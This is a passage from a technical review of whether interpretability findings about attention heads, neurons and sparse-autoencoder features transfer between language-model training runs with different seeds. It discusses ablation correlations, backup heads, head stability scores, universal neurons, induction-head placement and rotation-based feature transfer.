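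With only ten points, the correlations are very uncertain. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval is about −0.16 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.52, and about 0.11 to 0.92 for 0.69. These intervals are only rough, because they treat the components as a random sample, which they are not. Even so, the data clearly rule out a correlation of 0.99, but they don't show whether the reference's effects predict the new run's fairly well or hardly at all.

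One dominant component can also determine the result. In the reference, the effects of single heads range from almost zero to 23, for the head that tracks nesting depth. Suppose one component of a reference has an effect of 20 and the other nine have none. The correlation then depends on how the new run does that component's job:

| Effects in the new run | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The counterpart has the whole effect | 1 |
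| The counterpart and one other component have equal effects | 0.67 |
| The counterpart and two others have equal effects | 0.51 |
| A component other than the counterpart has the whole effect | −0.11 |

The middle two values are close to what McCann found, which shows how little can be learned about the smaller components from a single correlation. It doesn't show that the bracket networks split one head's function among two or three heads, since their other components have effects too. A high correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because a shared dominant head would produce one even if the other nine predictions were worthless. Publishing the ten effects side by side for each pair would be more useful.

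### Why rotation cannot explain the low correlations

McCann suggests that the failures in weights and component effects occur because the runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates. Rotation can make weights look different, but it cannot explain the failures in component effects because it leaves those effects unchanged.

Suppose run B is an exact copy of run A with its residual stream rotated by Q. If ablating a component changes A's stream from x + a to x + m, ablating its counterpart changes B's stream from (x + a)Q to (x + m)Q. B's later layers still undo Q, so the loss rises by the same amount in both networks. All component effects would match, and their correlation would be 1. Changes of coordinates inside a head also don't change the effects. Reordering heads only changes which effect belongs to which position, and a correct list of counterparts accounts for this.

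The low correlations must therefore have another cause. Either the search paired the wrong heads, or the runs divide the work differently among their heads. Sorting the heads in each layer by their effects, separately for each run, and pairing them in that order could help tell these apart. No other pairing within layers gives a higher correlation, so if this correlation is far below 0.99, no list of within-layer counterparts could have passed. A high correlation would not be evidence of a match, because the pairs are chosen using the same effects that are being compared.

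In Dhawan's fly model, components cannot be mismatched between copies. They are cell types whose wiring comes from a map of a real fly's brain, so every trained copy has the same named parts. Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, the cell types that flies use to detect motion, in 50 trained copies. The tested behaviour survived in at most two of eight video clips in 40 of the copies, and in three or more clips in the other ten. An effect found in one copy would therefore not have held in all the others, even with the components correctly matched.

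The rotation argument requires that an ablation remove the component's whole output and nothing else. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that breaks this condition. In GPT-2 small, an attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies them by one output matrix. The code zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers after this multiplication, instead of the head's own 64 numbers before it. Each number after the multiplication mixes contributions from all 12 heads. The effects measured with the faulty code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty method also removes particular coordinates of the residual stream, so its results do change under rotation, and a transfer study with this bug could find low correlations between equivalent runs.

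Huang also ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by their effect on a task of copying a repeated word sequence. The rankings from two separate halves of the prompts were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.974. If rankings in the bracket networks are similarly stable, the choice of test inputs cannot account for the correlations of 0.52 to 0.69.

Four of the five most important heads were in the first two layers. Removing them also hurt the network on simple addition, and a rerun with more prompts gave no clear evidence that the damage was specific to copying (p = 0.27). Heads in early layers may matter for almost everything. If so, component effects would correlate between runs even without a shared circuit, because early layers matter more in both. A good baseline for transfer is therefore to predict that every head has the average effect of its layer, and a list of counterparts is useful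 only if it gives better predictions than this baseline.

### How many heads carry the answer

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language models trained from different seeds can divide the same task among very different numbers of heads. They studied ten runs of Pythia-160m, mainly on indirect-object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that appears only once.

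He and colleagues did not ablate heads. They used an interchange intervention, which transplants activations from one prompt to another:

1. Make two prompts that differ only in which name appears twice, so that they have different correct answers.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the output of every head at the last token.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but give a chosen set of heads their saved outputs from the second.
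4. Count a success if the model now prefers the second prompt's answer.

A set of heads is sufficient if it succeeds on more than 90 per cent of 1,000 prompt pairs. The study tested each of the 144 heads alone and then searched for larger sets of up to 12 heads. The table shows the results at the end of training, including the smallest sufficient sets for three other tasks: choosing "is" or "are", choosing "she" or "he", and completing a repeated sequence of random words.

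| Run | Accuracy on names | Best single head on names | Heads needed: names | Heads needed: verbs | Heads needed: pronouns | Heads needed: repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 28.9% | 5 | 4 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 1 | 98.1% | 86.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 2 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 1 | 2 | 3 | over 12 |
| Seed 3 | 90.6% | 75.4% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 4 | 98.6% | 27.7% | 3 | 4 | 4 | over 12 |
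| Seed 5 | 98.4% | 23.6% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Seed 6 | 98.9% | 61.4% | 2 | 2 | 4 | over 12 |
| Seed 7 | 98.5% | 67.3% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 8 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Seed 9 | 96.0% | 88.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 | over 12 |

All ten runs solve the name task with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy. Two runs need only one head, four need two, and the other four need at least three. For the original run, He and colleagues ruled out every individual head and every pair, and the smallest sufficient set they found has five heads. The best individual head carries the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and on 23.6 per cent in another.

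These figures are the clearest evidence that the division of work between heads varies with the seed, because they don't depend on matching heads between runs and wouldn't change if a network were rotated or reordered. A description of seed 2 that assigns the whole task to one head would be wrong for seed 5, whichever head the researcher chose as its counterpart.

The counts depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 85 per cent instead of 90, one head would also be sufficient in seeds 1 and 9. The success rates of single heads better indicate how much the runs differ.

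Some of the variation between seeds also appears within a single run. He and colleagues followed the original run through training. From step 20,000 to the end, its accuracy on the name task stayed between 94 and 100 per cent, while the success rate of its best single head fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29. The smallest sufficient set of heads found grew from one to five over the same steps, changing size twelve times. Across all ten runs and four tasks, the size changed in 66 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy. Two seeds' runs might therefore differ at the end of training but have matched thousands of steps earlier. Researchers studying seeds should compare several late checkpoints of each run, so that they don't mistake this drift for an effect of the seed.

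The five GPT-2 small models from Stanford agree much more closely. He and colleagues tested every single head and every pair on 2,048 prompt pairs. In each model, no single head was sufficient and exactly one pair was:

| Stanford seed | Head in layer 8 | Other head | Success rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 | layer 10, head 10 | 96.3% |
| 49 | 0 | layer 10, head 7 | 90.7% |
| 81 | 7 | layer 10, head 5 | 97.5% |
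| 343 | 6 | layer 10, head 0 | 90.5% |
| 777 | 7 | layer 9, head 0 | 95.6% |

Layer and head numbers start at zero. The template "one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10" would fit all five models, with only the head numbers to fill in. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has the same basic design but a different training recipe, needs three heads, in layers 7 and 8. How well a description transfers may therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the seed.

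He and colleagues also trained 30 tiny recurrent networks to report whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Each network has six hidden units and is always correct. Two units are enough in ten of the networks, three in 19 and four in one. Because they tested every set of units in every possible context, neither an incomplete search nor sampling error can explain these differences.

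For language models, sampling error is a serious problem. The study derives the minimum average number of interventions needed to establish that a set's success rate μ exceeds a threshold τ, with a chance α of wrongly asserting it:

minimum = ln(1/α) / kl(μ, τ)

Here kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities. Near the threshold it is about (μ − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap between μ and τ quadruples the number of interventions needed. With a threshold of 90 per cent and an α of 5 per cent, testing a set that succeeds 94 per cent of the time takes about 290 interventions, and testing one that succeeds 91 per cent of the time takes about 5,200. In simulations on the Pythia runs, the study's procedure typically needed 2.3 times the minimum.

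Estimating success rates directly from a sample is much less reliable. In the GPT-2 models, testing all candidate sets on the same 100 prompts led to a false claim of sufficiency 38 per cent of the time when the best set fell half a percentage point short. With 2,000 prompts, the rate was still 16 per cent. The search compares many sets, and the one that scores highest on the sample often does so partly by chance.

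An interchange intervention shows which heads can carry the answer, but not which heads would hurt the network's performance if removed. It also covers only the last token, so it leaves out heads that act earlier in the sentence. These results make it likely that ablation effects also differ between seeds, but they don't measure the differences.

### Backup heads

A head can do an important job and still have a small component effect, because another head takes over when it is removed. The best-studied example is the name task in GPT-2 small, where three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name's score normally exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. Removing the name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together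 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

If only one of two runs has a backup, predictions from single ablations can fail even though the runs work the same way when intact. Single ablations cannot reveal the backup either, since removing it from the intact network changes nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement that examines one component at a time in the intact network. Their method therefore measures each head twice, before and after removing a known primary set S:

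score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z₀ − z_u)

The vector z₀ holds the intact network's scores for all possible next tokens, and the subscripts show which components have been removed. E measures the size of a change in these scores as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities and averaged over prompts. If removing a head has an effect of 0 in the intact network and 0.8 after S is removed, the head scores 0.8 and is probably a backup. A head whose effect is the same both times, whether 0.8 or 0, scores 0.

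When S was the three name movers, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time. The best score computed from the intact network alone did so 67 per cent of the time. Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. The figure then fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, so the method depends on having the right primary set. In a transfer, this set would come from the list of counterparts, and a wrong list could cause the method to miss the backups.

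Ablating all the heads with a given role together would make the comparison between runs fairer. If this has the same effect in both runs but ablating the heads singly does not, the runs probably share the mechanism and differ in how many heads carry it out. For Pythia's name task, where the number of heads ranges from one to at least three, predictions about groups seem more likely to transfer than predictions about single heads.

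### Learning which components correspond

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learn the list of counterparts by intervening on the target model instead of deriving it from weights. They transfer circuits from small models to larger ones, but the method would apply unchanged to models trained from different seeds.

It starts from a list of importance scores for the attention heads and MLP layers of the source model on some task, usually from a form of integrated gradients. A matrix W converts these scores s into scores for the target's components, and a sigmoid function turns each one into a number between 0 and 1:

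mask = sigmoid(sW)

The mask controls an intervention on the target model. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its value on the normal prompt and its value on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information:

new activation = mask × normal + (1 − mask) × altered

Training adjusts W to minimise the KL divergence between the target's normal output and its output under this mixture, plus a penalty on the average of the mask. Without the penalty, W could keep every component. The method does not need a known circuit in the target, but training requires many passes through the target. Once trained, W can convert the scores for a new task in one multiplication. It can also spread one source component's score over many target components, so it does not give a one-to-one matching.

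Shao and colleagues tested the predicted circuits on six tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They kept the highest-scoring components, corrupted the rest and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The score is the area under the curve of remaining performance against circuit size, from no components to the whole model. The table compares predicted circuits for tasks left out of W's training with circuits found directly in the target. An untrained W scores about 0.25.

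| Source and target | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2, small to large | 0.36 | 0.47 |
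| GPT-2, medium to large | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The method did best when transferring circuits from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where its circuits outperformed the ones found directly. This is limited evidence for the method, because the direct search did little better there than an untrained W on the name task (0.28), addition (0.26) and subtraction (0.25). The predicted circuits did much worse than the direct ones where the direct search worked well. On the name task in the larger GPT-2 models, direct circuits scored 1.30 and 1.42, while predicted ones scored between 0.22 and 0.30, even when W had been trained on that task.

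Shao and colleagues report success as a percentage of the direct score, which can also make the method look better than it is. Their best predicted circuit for multiple-choice questions, from the smallest Qwen model to the next, scored 0.30, or 28 per cent of the direct score of 1.07. An untrained W would get 23 per cent, so the method achieved only about 6 per cent of the possible improvement over that baseline.

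Controls on the most successful Llama pair show that the source scores matter. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the scores among the source's components, the result on subtraction fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The result on easy science questions fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so most of it came from W having learned which target components are generally useful. A test between seeds would need the same control, because any two runs have some components that matter for almost every task.

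Replacing W with a more flexible mapping, a small neural network, raised the average score on tasks from the training set from 0.38 to 0.50 but lowered it on unseen tasks from 0.44 to 0.32. Training W to reproduce the target's own importance scores, instead of its behaviour under intervention, gave an average of only 0.31 on unseen tasks. Unreliable importance scores in the target would explain this result, which favours fitting a correspondence to the target's behaviour under intervention.

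## Matching attention heads and neurons by their activity

Researchers can match attention heads and neurons across two runs by comparing their activity on the same text. This avoids most of the difficulty of weight matching, which has to undo reorderings and rotations before it can compare the runs, and which gives a poor list of counterparts if that search goes badly. For a given prompt, every attention head produces a table with a row and a column for each token. In every head of every run, the entry in row 7, column 3 is the share of the seventh token's attention that goes to the third. A neuron produces one number per token. Rotating the residual stream or changing coordinates inside a head doesn't change any of these numbers, so the researcher only has to work out which head or neuron in one run corresponds to which in the other.

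The method requires both runs to split text into the same tokens, as runs that differ only in their seed normally do. It also misses part of what a head does, because an attention table records where the head reads from but not what it writes to the residual stream. Two heads that always attend to the previous token would match perfectly even if one passed on the token's identity and the other passed on only whether it was a comma.

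### A stability score for attention heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used attention tables to measure how reliably a head in one run has a lookalike in others. They call the run under study the anchor. The score for a head h in the anchor takes four steps:

1. Run the anchor and a second run on the same prompt. Write out each attention table as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity between h's list and that of a head k in the same layer of the second run.
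2. Average this similarity over all prompts.
3. Do the same for every head k in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Do the same for every other run and average the results.

If there are N runs and a set P of prompts, and A_h(p) is head h's list on prompt p, the score is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_runs max_k [ 1/|P| × Σ_p cos(A_h(p), A_k(p)) ]

A score of 1 means that every other run has a head in the same layer with an identical attention pattern.

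Step 3 allows two heads to have the same partner. Suppose a layer has two heads, with these average similarities:

| | Second run, head 1 | Second run, head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, head 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Anchor, head 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both anchor heads are closest to head 1 of the second run, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. A one-to-one assignment, like the one in weight matching, has to use head 2 as well. The best such assignment has scores of 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.65. The best-match score also depends on which run is the anchor. If the second run were the anchor, its heads would score 0.9 and 0.4, an average of 0.65.

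Best-match scoring is useful for checking whether a run contains any head of a given kind. If one run has a single head for a job and the other has two, both can match it, whereas a one-to-one assignment would force the spare head onto an unrelated partner. But a high best-match score can be misleading when the goal is a list of counterparts, because two reference heads may match the same head in the new run.

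### How stable heads are across training runs

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 networks across 26 designs and compared their attention heads on 100 prompts. Twenty-four of the designs covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and one of two optimisers. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two designs were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, and they trained each of those five times.

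In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. The other deep designs followed the same pattern, with the least stable layer between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches between any layers, the scores rose only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring ones.

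AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, made heads more stable than plain Adam did in the eight- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, and it barely changed the models' perplexity. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with large query weights tended to be less stable. That correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 among the eight-layer designs. The size of the query weights is also a slightly flawed measure, because doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its attention unchanged. The comparison of optimisers is better evidence, and it suggests that results from plain Adam understate how well heads match in typical language models, which are mostly trained with weight decay.

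Stability in the middle layers also fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 words. Some of this fall is a property of the score. Take one head that always attends to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. On a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their tables is

√( (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n )

This is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Two heads that behave differently can therefore look similar on a short prompt, mostly because the first few tokens can attend to so few positions. The 100 main prompts had 15 to 80 tokens, and at those lengths the same two heads would score between 0.25 and 0.47. A stability of 0.70 is well above that range, but less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored zero.

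The high scores in early and late layers also need careful interpretation. Bali and colleagues compared heads within each layer too, and found that they were most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle ones. If all eight heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, each will closely match a head in another run, but the match does not show which head is its counterpart. Subtracting a head's average similarity to all the heads in the other run's layer from its match score would give a fairer comparison between layers.

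### Unstable heads and the residual stream

To test whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero, measured the rise in perplexity and correlated it with the head's stability, separately for each layer. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, but these tended to become more negative in later layers, meaning that the unstable heads there mattered more than the stable ones. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be at least about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so only the trend over many layers is usable evidence. The lay summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on the ICML conference site is more cautious than the paper's abstract, limiting the finding to "some deeper layers". If the finding holds, the heads that a circuit description most needs to locate in those layers are also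 the hardest to match.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each run, CKA computes how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two runs' similarities agree. Rotating the stream does not change the similarities within a run, so CKA would give a network and a rotated copy of it a perfect score.

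The residual score uses CKA to compare similarities between activations, while the head score compares attention tables entry by entry, so 0.8 on one need not mean as much as 0.8 on the other. Bali and colleagues also note that CKA can mislead. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would make the comparison fair. The conclusion is still plausible, because several heads can divide a job differently and still add up to the same residual stream.

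### Neurons that fire on the same tokens

The best-known measurement for neurons comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens in Stanford's five GPT-2 runs, at both sizes. They then matched each neuron in one run with the neuron in each of the other runs whose activations had the highest Pearson correlation with its own.

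With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other run by a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation, so that every column became a random mixture of neurons. They then searched these mixtures for the best match:

excess correlation = average over the other runs of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

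If a neuron's best match in each of the other runs has a correlation of 0.80 and its best mixture has a correlation of 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they said that no threshold is right in principle. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons exceeded this threshold, compared with 4.16 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160m.

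The few universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. One fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical text, and another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Universal neurons are inactive on most tokens and fire strongly on a few. A neuron with a good match in one run usually had a good match in all the others, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

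A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), reports similar figures for GPT-2 small. It followed five runs through training, comparing each neuron with those in one other run at a time. The share of neurons above the 0.5 threshold rose from 4.74 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 per cent after 300,000. Changing the threshold affected the share far more than further training did. At 300,000 steps, 11.33 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, and 2.41 per cent passed 0.6. More than 80 per cent of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, so most of these matches are not short-lived coincidences.

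Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, but setting all the others to zero changed them little. This would mean that GPT-2 works almost normally without about 94 per cent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The paper calls the second group "control" neurons, so the comparison may have used only a sample of them. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. A fair test would compare equal numbers of universal and other neurons in the same layer.

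The newest measurement, from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), covers much larger language models, with up to 30 billion parameters, but compares different model families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) instead of seeds. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest partner, so no neuron can be matched twice. The number of matches grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 to 2 million neurons would give about ten times as many matched neurons, but their share of the total would fall to about a fifth of its previous value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend.

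Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition between features. A network represents more features than it has neurons. Features that reduce the loss a lot get a neuron nearly to themselves, and these neurons recur because the same features are important in every model. The remaining neurons each mix many features of lesser importance, and the mixtures differ from model to model. As networks grow, the number of features with their own neuron rises, but more slowly than the number of neurons.

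This account also fits the small shares of neurons that match between seeds. It is less clear whether the share falls with size when only the seed changes. The share was lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but it was as low as GPT-2 medium's in Pythia-160m, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. In all these networks, most neurons have no close counterpart in another run, so a description that names individual neurons will usually fail to transfer.

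### Where previous-token heads form

Instead of searching for the best partner, a researcher can define a type of head by what it attends to and look for that type in every run. Trott did this for heads that attend to the preceding token, which the study calls 1-back heads. If A(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j, a head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

R = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

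A head that gives on average 60 per cent of its attention to the preceding token scores 0.6. Trott measured this score on ten English stories for nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14 to 410 million parameters), at 16 points in training.

In every run, 1-back attention rose steeply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The curves of two runs with the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of runs with different sizes reached 0.95. These numbers overstate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off are highly correlated. The narrow range of steps at which the rise began, roughly 512 to 2,000, is better evidence that the runs agree. The rise began slightly earlier in larger models, which also reached higher scores.

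The position of these heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, so a description that placed them in layer 3 would be wrong for some seeds even if it left out the head number. Trott measured only attention, so these results do not show that the heads perform the same function in every run.

### What fixes the position of an induction head

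Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested whether the starting weights determine where induction heads form in a 12-layer Llama design with 144 heads. In each experiment, they trained the model on English three times from the same starting weights for what they call the body, which is everything between the embedding and the output matrix. The three runs had different starting embeddings, data orders and tokenizers.

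To find induction heads and previous-token heads, they fed each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A head counted as an induction head if tokens in the repeat gave, on average, more than 30 per cent of their attention to the token after their own first occurrence. It counted as a previous-token head if tokens gave, on average, more than 50 per cent of their attention to the token just before them. The test does not depend on the meaning of the tokens, which are random, so it also works on models with different tokenizers.

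One body was random. The others, called donors, had already trained on other data: English text, sequences of part-of-speech tags, or strings of brackets in which pairs of different kinds may cross. The overlap below is the Jaccard index between the sets of heads in two runs, averaged over the three pairs of runs. The last column is the correlation between the scores of all 144 heads.

| Starting body | Type of head | Heads in all three runs | Heads in any run | Overlap | Correlation of scores |
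|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Previous-token | 0 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Random | Induction | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Trained on brackets | Previous-token | 1 | 8 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Trained on brackets | Induction | 0 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | Previous-token | 3 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Trained on part-of-speech tags | Induction | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Trained on English | Previous-token | 2 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
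| Trained on English | Induction | 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

From the random body, the three runs formed 12 induction heads in 12 different places. This is about what chance would produce, since each run had four on average and two random sets of four heads out of 144 share a head only about one time in nine. So giving the three runs the same starting weights in every head did not determine which heads would become induction heads. The bracket donor had no induction heads, and its three runs also formed them in different places. The English and part-of-speech donors already had induction heads, and the later runs kept them in the same places.

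Fittschen and colleagues then wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random body. They used some statistics from the English donor but copied none of its weights, and they put each part of the circuit in the same heads the donor uses for it. After training, the induction heads were still in those positions. The median perplexity after 30 million words was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English donor and 88.4 for a random start. Once an induction circuit is in place, whether learned or written by hand, further training tends to leave it in the same heads. Fittschen and colleagues tried the hand-written circuit only in the donor's positions, so it might not work as well in others.

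A fine-tuned model inherits its heads from the base model, so "layer 5, head 8" will probably refer to the same thing in both, but it will not in models trained separately.

### Attention summed over all heads

Training runs can differ in where their heads are located and still give similar amounts of attention to the same tokens. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared models without matching any heads. For each token in a document, they summed the attention it receives from all heads and all later positions, weighting each head's attention by the size of the vector the head writes from that token. This gives each model one attention profile per document. They compared the profiles by rank correlation after removing the effect of token position.

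Pythia models of the same size from different seeds agreed at 0.82 on average, over 225 pairs. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions agreed at 0.97, over 12 pairs. Profiles of two different documents had a correlation close to zero, so the agreement depends on the text. Maiorca and colleagues warn that the seed figure is not directly comparable with the others, because they scored those pairs on longer stretches of text. The 0.82 average also includes models with as few as 14 million parameters, which agreed less, while the average among the runs with 410 million parameters was 0.90. A change of seed still seems to alter the profile more than instruction tuning does, but by less than the gap between 0.82 and 0.97.

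High agreement here is weak evidence that two runs share a mechanism. Maiorca and colleagues show that the attention profile roughly tracks how strongly the model's output depends on each input token. They also prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must depend on their inputs in nearly the same way. Similar behaviour alone could therefore explain the agreement. In Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention heads, the output's dependence on each token matched the transformers' attention profiles about as well as a transformer's dependence did.

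### What a role transfers and an index does not

An index such as "layer 5, head 1" identifies a head within one training run. The layer number helps locate the matching head in another run, since most heads have their best match in the same layer or a neighbouring one, but the head number does not help.

Researchers can test for a role such as "induction head" in any network. If a head has this role, they can predict what it will attend to on repeated random tokens, that it will depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and that removing it will make the model worse at completing repetitions. Each of these predictions can fail in a new run, so researchers can find that a role doesn't transfer. Matching heads by index provides no such test, because an index always points to some head in the new run, even if that head has nothing to do with the circuit.

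The connection between two roles can also serve as a test. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how strongly one head reads what another writes, using a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the first head writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix through which the second reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating the stream changes W and R in ways that cancel in the product, so the score needs no alignment between runs. For all five induction heads in GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head had the highest score among the heads writing into their keys. A researcher could therefore look in another run for the head that the induction heads' keys read from most strongly. Wang did not test this on runs from different seeds.

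A weakness of role labels is that they depend on a cut-off. With the English donor, the sets of previous-token heads had an overlap of only 0.44, although the scores of all heads had a correlation of 0.92. Reporting every head's score avoids treating heads just above and just below the cut-off as different kinds of component.

Heads without the label can also contribute to the behaviour. Wang measured how much GPT-2 small's loss falls when a block of random tokens repeats. Replacing the outputs of the five labelled induction heads with their averages removed 60.8 per cent of this reduction. Doing the same to 30 heads that Wang had found from the connection scores, including those five, removed 94.7 per cent. Replacing the outputs of random groups with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed about 2 per cent. The 25 unlabelled heads in Wang's group may include backups and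 heads that supply the induction heads with information. A specification that listed only the labelled heads would leave out about a third of the effect, even in the network it came from.

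## Rotating activations to carry features between runs

Researchers can compare attention patterns and neuron activity between runs without aligning anything first. Features stored as directions in the residual stream are harder to compare. If an SAE direction represents "this text is in French" in the first run, the same direction probably represents something unrelated in the second. One could fit a rotation that maps the second run's activations onto the first run's, then apply the first run's SAE to the rotated activations.

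### Fitting the rotation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

z = ReLU((x − b) W_enc + c)

x̂ = z W_dec + b

The vectors b and c are learned offsets, and each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. The transfer works on one site at a time, meaning a fixed point in the network such as the output of layer 3:

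1. Run both networks on the same text and record the activation at the site for every token.
2. Subtract each run's average activation. Stack the results into two matrices, A₀ for the reference and A_N for the new run, so that the same row in both belongs to the same token.
3. Find the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖A_N R − A₀‖². This is the Procrustes problem from weight matching, with activations in place of weights.
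4. Feed the rotated activations to the reference run's SAE and measure how well it reconstructs them.

The usual measure is explained variance (EV), where x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens:

EV = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, and always predicting the average activation gives an EV of 0. EV can also be negative. For example, if the reconstructions vary as much as the activations but are uncorrelated with them, the squared error is twice the variance and EV is −1.

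McCann applied this procedure to the bracket networks and to nine Pythia-70m runs. The SAEs had eight features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 512 for the bracket networks and 4,096 for Pythia. The table gives the range over sites inside the networks. For Pythia, the range also includes the input to the first layer.

| Networks compared | EV before rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
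| Bracket runs with shared embedding and output matrices | below 0 | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Bracket runs trained separately | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m runs | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In the bracket runs with shared matrices, the rotated activations scored within 0.025 of the SAE's score on the run it came from. In Pythia, the middle layers did best and the input to the first layer did worst. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates, and that SAE features are universal up to that rotation. Fitting the rotation clearly helps, but whether this shows that the runs share features depends on what EV measures.

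### What a high explained variance shows

EV compares each rotated activation with its own reconstruction. It doesn't check whether the same features fire on the same tokens in both runs.

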